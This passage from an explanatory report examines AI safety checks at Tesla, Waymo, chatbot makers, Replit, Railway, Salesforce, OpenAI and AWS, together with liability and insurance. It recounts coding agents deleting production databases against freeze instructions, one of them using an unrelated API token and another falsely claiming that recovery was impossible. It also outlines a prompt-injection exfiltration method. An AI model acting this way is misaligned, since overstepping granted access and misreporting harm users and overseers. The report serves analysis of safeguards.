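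These reports don't establish that a coded rule would have helped. A rule that holds the car at red lights would have stopped it if it recognised the red light and drove on anyway, but not if it mistook the red light for a green one. Some drivers complained that the car displayed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error, but the display doesn't reliably show what the driving network used.

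NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, asks for the information needed to separate the two cases. For every crash, Tesla has to provide a timeline that includes how the system classified each signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA could then count the crashes in which the system classified the signal correctly but the car still broke the law. By then the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44, although publicity may have encouraged more people to complain.

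The agency is also concerned about whether an attentive driver could have intervened when the car suddenly changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Some of the reports describe little or no warning. Tesla relies on the driver to catch the network's mistakes, so its main remaining safeguard fails when a mistake leaves no time to react.

After Tesla asked for more time and reported that 8,313 records still needed to be read by hand, NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for parts of the response to 23 February. In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) listed the inquiry among the matters Tesla still faced. The inquiry's status since then is unclear. NHTSA upgraded a separate inquiry, on poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall.

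A newer complaint concerns cars that no customer is expected to supervise. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and the agency hasn't decided whether to investigate. A hand-written speed cap would suit this problem fairly well, since software can check the car's location and the time against a map of school zones and their hours. It would still need to handle school holidays and limits that apply only when lights are flashing.

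Despite these complaints, Tesla reports that cars with Full Self-Driving engaged travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision away from highways, roughly seven times the US average of about 0.7 million. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that it is fairer to compare them with Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features on, which reduces the advantage to 1.7 times. That implies about 3 million miles per major collision for the manually driven Teslas, more than four times the US average, so most of the sevenfold difference is present even when people drive. The remaining 1.7-fold difference could also reflect who uses the software and on which roads, and it measures the network together with a human supervisor.

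### Waymo's crashes, recalls and freeway suspension

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so its crash record doesn't depend on a supervising driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the mileage is large and the human benchmark is more demanding than a national average that includes every kind of road and car.

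The same article reports that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Its service on city streets continued, at more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet at the end of November.

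Waymo hasn't explained publicly why the layer that checks every trajectory against traffic law didn't stop a car from driving into a closed road. The layer may have worked correctly on incomplete information. A stored map doesn't show a closure that began that evening, so the car has to recognise it from cones, signs and parked police cars. Three months earlier, Waymo had presented the interpretation of a police officer's hand signals as a strength of its slower, Gemini-trained model. If that part of the system misread the scene, the layer would have had no closure to check the trajectory against.

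These incidents are compatible with the 82% figure because a car can avoid most ordinary crashes and still behave badly in an unusual situation. In a closure full of workers, one failure could injure several people, and a crash average contains little information about that risk until such a crash happens.

### Why crash records can't isolate the effect of a check

It is tempting to compare Waymo's record with Tesla's and credit the difference to the validation layer. But the two companies differ in many other ways. Suppose one company's cars crash at 0.2 times the rate of another's, and each difference between them multiplies the rate by some factor. With s for sensors, m for maps, r for routes, h for human supervision and c for the checks on the model,

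s·m·r·h·c = 0.2.

This is one equation with five unknowns, so we can't tell from the crash totals whether the checks reduced crashes. If the first four factors multiply to 0.2, then c is 1 and the checks made no difference. If they multiply to 0.4, the checks halved the crash rate. If they multiply to 0.1, the checks doubled it, perhaps through needless braking in traffic.

Any of the other factors could matter a lot. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla's driving software uses cameras for vision. In the poor-visibility inquiry, NHTSA asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. If radar would have prevented some of those nine crashes, those ones are evidence about sensors, not rules. Waymo also drives in areas it has chosen and mapped in detail, whereas Tesla's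 customers use the software almost anywhere. Supervision can distort the record in either direction, because drivers may be alert and prevent crashes the network would have caused, or complacent and fail to prevent them.

Waymo could measure the effect of its layer by recording every trajectory the layer rejects and running it in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. To use invented figures, if the layer rejected one trajectory every 10,000 miles and one in 100 of those would have led to a crash, it would prevent one crash per million miles, or about 270 over the distance in Waymo's analysis. Engineers could then repeat the test with only the explicit limits switched on, to separate the effect of the layer's hand-written part from that of its learned part. Neither of Waymo's two articles reports a test like this.

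For Tesla, the most useful comparison is between versions 11 and 12, which ran on many of the same cars with the same cameras and owners. NHTSA has asked for the software version in each incident and the miles driven each month with the system engaged. Those figures would allow a rough estimate of violations per mile before and after the change. But version 12 replaced the driving software as a whole, so the estimate couldn't show the effect of removing any particular safeguard.

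The public may never see the figures, because Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat its answers as confidential business information. Tesla already withholds details of crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes an August crash in New Jersey that killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Police reported that the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA listed its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", which doesn't prove that the software caused the crash. The company redacted other details. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports similar redactions for two crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. Without those details, nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether a check failed, worked as designed or was never there.

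## Chatbots and software agents: checks dropped, missing and restored

After a Tesla crash, outsiders often can't tell whether a check failed or never existed. Failures of chatbots and software agents are usually easier to reconstruct, because users can save the conversation or the command and post it online. But the companies involved may disagree about who changed what and why.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, funded researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) says it delivered an interactive programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The version the researchers tested could only choose from a limited set of prewritten replies. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the research, told Michigan Public's *An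 eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the team scripted every reply because AI wasn't ready for this group of people.

The script was an unusually strong non-learned component. It guaranteed that a person had written every sentence a user saw, so an expert could read them all in advance. It couldn't guarantee that the sentences were good or that Tessa would pick the right one.

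Cass, the company that ran Tessa for free, added an "enhanced question and answer feature" in 2022 that used generative AI to write new replies. In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa went on to advise her to lose one to two pounds a week and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is common dieting advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots.

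Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, says NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says nobody told the charity about it and that NEDA would have refused. Either way, NEDA seems to have promoted the chatbot without knowing that the script no longer limited its replies. Rauws called the change a "systems upgrade", and nobody has attributed it to upkeep or competition. A vendor that runs many chatbots might well prefer to upgrade them together, but that is a guess about Cass's reason.

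The generative feature probably produced the advice Maxwell received. Thompson says the experts who designed Tessa would never have scripted it, and Rauws blames the same feature for an earlier reply that broke NEDA's guidelines. But scripted text may have caused another earlier complaint. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws says this text was prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team didn't write it.

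If Rauws is correct, the script also contained harmful advice, but that advice was easier to correct. Someone removed the snack advice soon after Ostroff reported it, and a purely scripted chatbot couldn't have produced it again in different words. Deleting one answer doesn't fix the problem in a generative chatbot, because it can give the same bad advice in many other ways.

NEDA was also closing its human helpline after more than 20 years. In March 2023 Thompson told the volunteers that the charity would move towards AI-assisted technology, including Tessa, although she later said the closure and the move to AI were separate decisions. A script written for a prevention programme couldn't have answered many of the open-ended questions that helpline callers would have brought. A charity in that position has a reason to want a more flexible chatbot, even if NEDA never asked for one.

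### Woebot

The therapy chatbot Woebot launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. According to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025), its maker told users by email in April 2025 that the app would close on 30 June. AI Health Guide, a website that compares therapy apps, describes Woebot's format as scripted and multiple-choice, and argues that it felt dated to people who had tried large language models.

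*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, instead blamed the shutdown mainly on the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) requirements for marketing authorisation. These were already a problem before the company tried to add generative AI. When it did, it found that the FDA had no guidance on testing products built on language models. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) summarises Darcy's view as AI moving faster than the agency could regulate it.

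Woebot's scripted version was expensive to get authorised, and the company didn't know what evidence a generative version would need. Darcy is the best available source on the decision, though a founder may find it easier to blame a regulator than weak demand. The company's interest in generative AI suggests it felt some pressure from newer chatbots, but Darcy's reported comments don't show how much.

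The closure is weak evidence that firms remove safety rules to save money, because nobody replaced Woebot's script with a model. But it shows that a scripted design didn't make authorisation affordable. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on a new product that will avoid the FDA. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) describes how the agency's advisers met in November 2025, months after the app closed, to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression built on a language model.

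Generative therapy apps have closed too. The founder of Yara, one such app, told Fortune (2025) that he shut it down because he had come to doubt that models trained on the internet and then adjusted to behave well were the right basis for a therapy product. Finances also mattered, because Yara had run out of money in July. But an investment fund was interested, and the founder felt he couldn't pitch to it in good conscience.

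### Replit's shared database

The main danger from an agent that can change files and databases is often its actions rather than its replies. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which holds the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the lost records covered about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data was real but the app was a demo.

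Lemkin had declared a code freeze and written eleven warnings in capital letters telling the agent not to change anything. These warnings were only text, and Replit had no setting that enforced a freeze. It also used one database for previews, testing and live data, so a command meant for an experiment could destroy customer records.

The missing control was separation between development and production. Software teams usually give each its own database and credentials, so that a mistake in one can't reach the other. Backups did exist, and Lemkin recovered the data even though the agent had told him recovery was impossible.

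Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company's response included automatic separation of the two databases, better recovery tools and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. Lemkin welcomed these measures but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze.

Replit's documentation now describes much stricter limits on its agent. The agent cannot modify the production database, and it inspects live data through a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. But if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the publishing tool drops the column's data.

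Older apps also got the boundary later. Under Replit's previous infrastructure, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the copy and the original could write to the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes the agent as Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it met a mismatch between credentials. What followed took one command:

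1. The agent searched for a way to fix the mismatch and found an API token, a password for software, in an unrelated file.
2. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in his account at Railway, the company that hosted the database.
3. The agent used it to ask Railway's API to delete a storage volume, apparently assuming that the volume belonged only to staging.
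4. Railway checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups PocketOS could see, which left a copy three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

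Railway later recovered everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which differs from Crane's in places. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token on the website gave it far more access than the task needed. Crane believed the backups were gone, while Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies off-site. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record dated three days after the deletion, still lists significant data loss.

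The two cases lacked different controls:

| Ordinary control | Replit, July 2025 | Railway, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access to test and live data | Missing, since both used one database | Available, but the stored token covered the whole account |
| Confirmation or delay before deletion | None that stopped the agent | A 48-hour delay on the website, none in the API |
| Protected backups | Present, though the agent denied it | Off-site copies survived, but the customer couldn't see or use them |

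Railway had already built the most useful control into its website, but not into its API, because deployment scripts had long relied on commands that ran immediately. The agent used the API directly, so the control did not apply.

PocketOS also had written rules. Crane quotes one that barred the agent from running destructive or irreversible git commands, such as a forced overwrite, unless the user asked. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, though a sensible reader would extend the rule to deleting a database. When asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. This statement is weak evidence about the cause, though people often cite it as a confession, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to whatever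 led to the action.

### A delay or a confirmation

Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a confirmation by text message. Railway chose a delay instead. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says Railway now delays deleting backups too.

A delay has an advantage over most of the guards described so far because it doesn't require judging whether an action is harmful. Every deletion goes through and can be reversed for two days, so there are no false blocks. The delay uses some storage, and it may inconvenience a customer who needs data gone immediately. A confirmation step depends on the person who answers, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

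The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. Someone would almost certainly notice the loss of a production database in that time, and Crane was contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But an archive that nobody opens until the end of the quarter could be lost permanently. A delay also doesn't prevent an outage, although clicking "undo" should restore a database in far less time than the more than 30 hours Crane waited without knowing whether recovery was possible.

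Some of the risk remains because Railway's *Public API* still offers an account token that can perform any action the user is authorised to take. Abdelwahab recommends that agents instead connect through a Railway service with short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, or bypass the service if it finds an old token on the computer, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

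The same problem limits a guard that the developer Patrick Lambert built for a personal assistant and describes in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (2026). The guard assumes that a tool can change data unless it is marked read-only. It holds each call to such a tool until Lambert approves it on his phone, then checks that the call is identical to the one he approved. Lambert says a control like this would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. It might have, but only if it had covered the general command line that the agent used to contact Railway. Asking for approval of every command would also have led to approval fatigue.

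Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic when Railway announced its fix. Crane argues that Cursor shares the blame because its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands. He also says that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced its read-only planning mode. If so, Cursor did have a rule about what the agent could change, but an ordinary programming error made it fail.

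### Agentforce

Salesforce, a customer-management software company, moved in the opposite direction from Cass. Its Agentforce product lets businesses build agents for jobs such as customer service. According to Salesforce's guide for software architects, the earlier version used a language model to choose every step in real time. The same request could lead to different steps at different times, and agents sometimes sent customers back to steps they had already finished.

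Salesforce presented a language called Agent Script in October 2025, and the redesigned product became generally available in February 2026. Developers can now write some instructions as code, which always runs, and others as prompts for the model. The guide uses a bank transfer as its main example:

1. The script asks for the two accounts and the amount until it has all three.
2. Code compares the amount with a transfer limit. If the amount is too high, the code marks the request as invalid and the model explains the options to the customer.
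3. The platform keeps the transfer tool off the list of tools the model can call until the request is marked valid.

The third step is a proper guard because the model can't call a tool that the platform hasn't given it. The guide sensibly warns developers never to let the model set the variable that unlocks the tool.

The example also offers customers who exceed the limit the option to split the payment into several transfers. The limit therefore has the same weakness as the $100 refund cap, because it restricts each payment but not the total. Developers can also disable a check by accident. Salesforce recommends putting some business rules in code that runs after the model responds, but the platform skips that code whenever an action is set to show its result directly to the customer.

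Salesforce added rules to its agents for commercial reasons. Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025) reports the company's argument that a general agent is easy to set up but can't be used at scale without verifying customers' identities. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* adds that lack of control kept business agents in the "shallow end of the pool", answering simple questions. Rules let Salesforce sell agents for more valuable work. They also save money and time, because even a simple exchange used to need at least three calls to the model and a coded step needs none. Cost and speed, which firms often give as reasons to remove rules, favoured adding them in this case.

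People disagree about whether Salesforce lost faith in language models. Thomas Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, cites a report in The Information that quoted Sanjana Parulekar, a marketing executive at the company, as saying it had "more trust in the LLM a year ago". Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, rejected that reading and called the models remarkable, but said that 90% consistency isn't acceptable in finance or healthcare. The two statements are compatible, because a firm can admire a model and still refuse to let it run a whole process. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time, a figure that Salesforce's chief executive has given for overall accuracy, will complete only about 70% of five-step tasks without an error (0.93⁵).

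### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that protects private data from prompt injection. In such an attack, someone might hide text on a web page to make ChatGPT open an address on the attacker's server, with the user's salary added to the end. The attacker can then read the salary in the server's records, even if no page exists at that address.

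Lockdown Mode blocks the last step by letting ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker's server receives nothing. For the same reason, the setting turns off or limits agent mode, deep research, file downloads and images from the web. Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the design because code enforces these limits and a cleverly worded attack can't override them. He also notes the implication that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

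According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't stop hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file from reaching the model and making its answers wrong. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company accounts, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app that lets ChatGPT post where outsiders can read would again allow data to leak.

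OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June. It is off unless a user or administrator turns it on, and personal users can switch it off for a single chat. OpenAI says most people don't need it, which may be true. But making it the default would disable several of ChatGPT's most heavily promoted features, so the company would have a strong reason to keep it optional even if more people needed it.

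### Policy checks at Amazon Web Services

AWS sells a similar control to developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced a service that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules, and AWS made it generally available in March 2026. The calls pass through a gateway outside the agent's code, so the agent can't edit the check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that large companies benefit because their security and compliance teams can change the rules without modifying the agent.

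Developers have to create a policy engine, write its rules and attach it to a gateway, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. The gateway then denies any call that no rule permits. Developers can also run rules in a log-only mode, which records what the check would have decided but blocks nothing. This is a good way to find false blocks before they affect users, but the rules won't prevent any accidents unless the team switches to enforcement.

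Like Railway's website, the gateway can check only the requests that go through it, so it wouldn't have checked the PocketOS agent's request, which went directly to Railway with a token from a file.

In June 2026 AWS added content checks to the same layer (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). A guardrail can now score a request, for example on how much it resembles an attack, and a written rule can block the request if the score is too high. If a trained model produces the score, the rule has the same weakness as a braking rule that relies on learned perception.

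### Who gets the checks

| Control | Who can use it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's separate databases | All users, including amateurs | Yes, with some set-up on older apps |
| Railway's 48-hour delay | All customers | Yes |
| Agentforce's scripted gates | Businesses that build agents | No, developers write them |
| Lockdown Mode | Organisations and personal users | No |
| AgentCore policy checks | Developers on AWS | No, but they deny by default once attached |

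The two controls that apply by default both followed an embarrassing public accident, and neither removes a feature that many customers would miss. Lockdown Mode, which does remove features, isn't on by default. Agentforce and AWS can't supply complete rules in advance, because only the customer knows its own transfer limit or refund policy. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving the rules to customers, but protection then depends on whether a customer has someone who can write them. A bank will have such a person, but PocketOS, a small business, didn't know that its token could delete its database.

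Five controls are too few to show that accidents cause safer defaults, but the timing in these two cases is persuasive because Masad and Railway both linked their changes to the deletions.

### Rules about speech and rules about access

These cases can be read as firms removing rules about what a model may say while adding rules about which systems an agent may use. The upkeep argument is a reason to expect this, since a script can't cover everything users might ask, but a company can list its databases and payment tools.

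The evidence that firms are adding or restoring checks is fairly strong. Replit, Railway, OpenAI and AWS all added explicit limits on access within about a year. But firms advertise new safeguards and seldom announce removing one, so public sources will make the trend look more uniform than it is. Claude Code is a partial exception, since Anthropic kept fixed rules and a sandbox but gave a classifier many of the approvals that users once handled.

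The first half has much less support. A vendor's upgrade, which the charity says it never approved, removed the limits of Tessa's script, and Woebot closed with its script in place. Both were chatbots for mental health, a setting in which an unsuitable reply can do serious harm, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary customer service.

Salesforce is the clearest counterexample, because some of its new rules govern conversation. Thattai cites Adecco, a recruitment company that uses agents to interview job candidates. The model can phrase the questions naturally, but the agent must follow the same process with every candidate. An employer may later have to show that it treated people alike, and a written sequence makes that much easier. Scripts seem to be returning where a business must be able to prove that it took a step, such as asking a question or making a payment.

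Salesforce may eventually drop its scripts. In an article on why language models need them, it predicts that agents will "graduate from following scripted controls", and calls the script a best friend "for now". If models become consistent enough, a company might reasonably drop a script that only keeps an agent from losing its place. Railway's delay would still be worth keeping, because people and ordinary programs also delete the wrong database.

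## Liability, insurance and buyers

In the invented example used earlier, a firm that pays for 30% of the damage saves $330,000 a year by dropping a guard that society would be better off keeping. Courts, insurers and customers can reverse that choice without telling the firm how to build its product. If the firm has to pay for 60% of the damage, the guard saves it $960,000 a year instead of $480,000. The guard still costs $810,000 a year, so the firm gains $150,000 a year by keeping it.

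The harm share depends on proof as well as legal rights. Suppose the law entitles victims to compensation for three-quarters of the damage, but they recover only 40% of that because many never sue and others can't prove their case. The harm share is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Better access to evidence could raise the recovery rate to 80% and the share to 0.6, even without any new right to sue.

### Negligence and strict liability

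In a negligence case, the court asks whether the firm left out a reasonable precaution. Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the injury times the size of the loss. The guard in the example costs $810,000 and averts $1.6 million of harm, so a firm that omits it is negligent. If a better model halves the rate of incidents, the guard averts only $800,000 of harm, and omitting it becomes reasonable.

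Under strict product liability, the court asks whether the product was defective, so a careful firm can still lose. This test overlaps with the negligence test when the complaint is about design. In many US states the claimant has to show a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the firm could have built at acceptable cost, and this involves much the same weighing of costs and benefits as negligence does.

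The tests differ more once the firm has a guard. In the example, two incidents a year still get past the guard and cause $400,000 of damage. A firm that took every reasonable precaution owes nothing for these incidents under negligence, but it may have to pay under strict liability if a defect caused them. Strict liability therefore gives the firm a reason to look for improvements that negligence law doesn't require.

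A claimant has a stronger case under either test if the firm left out a cheap, well-known check, because the claimant can describe the check exactly, estimate its price and name other firms that use it. The firm can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors leave the check out too. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although radios weren't yet standard on tugs. Railway would have had trouble arguing that a delay before deletion was impractical, since its own website already had one.

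The claimant also has to prove causation by showing that the missing check would have prevented the harm. This is easy for a simple coded rule. An expert can apply a $100 limit to the recorded request for $140 and show that the code would have blocked it. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash provided similar evidence about emergency braking, but it was less conclusive because the simulations relied on assumptions.

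Causation is much harder to prove when the alleged harm comes from a conversation. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in July 2026. The suit alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, ChatGPT deepened the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI could argue that his illness would have taken the same course anyway. The safer design in such a case might well be a learned guard, because a word list can't reliably distinguish a delusion from a novel someone is writing.

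US law on chatbots is still developing. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims, and that courts have refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Settlements compensate the people who sued, but they don't show other firms which safeguards a court would expect.

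### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends strict liability to software, including AI systems and programs that run online. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. Each member state must pass its own law to apply the directive, and some are late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

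A product is defective under the directive if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, people can legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable. These provisions do not require manufacturers to use hand-written rules.

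Some details affect the defences AI firms are likely to use. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. This would weaken a carmaker's argument that the driver should have been watching, though a court can still reduce the compensation if the victim was at fault. A vendor that removes a check in an update can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when first sold. But a later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so a firm can add a guard after an accident without conceding liability.

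The directive also makes defects easier to prove:

1. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits this to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.
2. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
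3. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.
5. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions.

Coded checks could help a firm in court. A log showing that a validator ran, the value it tested and the result is evidence a judge can easily follow. A firm that relied on training alone would have to argue from the model's general record. However, a firm with coded checks would also have to hand over the log if it showed that the check was off.

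The directive covers only some kinds of damage, as these examples show:

| Failure | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A chatbot's advice worsens an eating disorder | Possibly. Medically recognised psychological harm counts, but "information" is not a product, so a firm could dispute whether the software or only its advice was at fault |
| An agent destroys someone's family photos | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
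| An agent deletes a company's customer records | No, because the data is professional |
| An agent sends money to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The Replit and PocketOS deletions belong in the fourth row. The directive therefore gives carmakers a much stronger incentive than it gives makers of business agents.

### Where liability runs out

A firm can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, but it often can for damage the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client, and explains that the directive doesn't cover lost money. US courts also usually leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law. The share of harm that a vendor of software agents pays for may therefore be close to whatever its contract specifies, which could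 be almost nothing.

Politicians have discussed going further. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the centrist parties were split over reviving the proposal. In the US, several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse. They argue that this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

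Neither proposal would solve the problem of a firm that causes more damage than it can pay for. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps the victims, but it doesn't encourage firms to keep their guards unless riskier firms have to contribute more.

### The 2026 insurance exclusions

Insurance can weaken the incentive that liability creates. Suppose the firm with a 60% harm share buys a policy that pays 90% of its damages, at a premium that is the same with or without the guard. The guard now saves the firm only $96,000 a year, which is less than the guard costs, so the firm drops it. The insurer would have received the other $864,000 of the saving. If the insurer offers a discount of more than $714,000 for keeping the guard, the firm keeps it. The effect of insurance on safety components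 depends on whether insurers find out about them and adjust their prices.

Many insurers are deciding whether to cover AI at all. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses by default because they did not exclude them. Most US general liability insurers build on standard forms drafted by Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Another applies to products after sale. The law firm Lathrop GPM considers this exclusion particularly relevant to companies whose AI-enabled products could contribute to physical harm.

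Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the forms define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create "content or responses". The definition doesn't mention safeguards, so a chatbot company with excellent safeguards could lose its cover as easily as one with none. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, in policies that cover directors and professional errors.

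It isn't clear how many insurers use these exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells cover for the resulting gap, predicted that 95% of carriers would adopt them immediately. But a Verisk executive who helped write them didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026). The lawyer Alana McMullin told the magazine that she expects rapid adoption, though some insurers may charge more for the risk instead. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

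An insurance exclusion might help preserve guards because it returns the whole loss to the firm, which then has the same incentive as an uninsured one. This works only if the firm can pay. A small company without cover may go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

Insurers worry most that one fault will produce many claims at once, which gives them a reason to like fixed limits. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run and turns one bad unit into thousands of identical claims. Insurers have little loss history for estimating how often this will happen, but a hard cap lets them calculate the worst case. If code limits an agent to $100 per refund and 500 refunds a day across all sessions, the agent can't pay out more than $50,000 a day, whatever the model outputs. A learned guard that catches 99% of bad refunds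 may have a better record, but it doesn't set a maximum loss.

### Insurance that asks for controls

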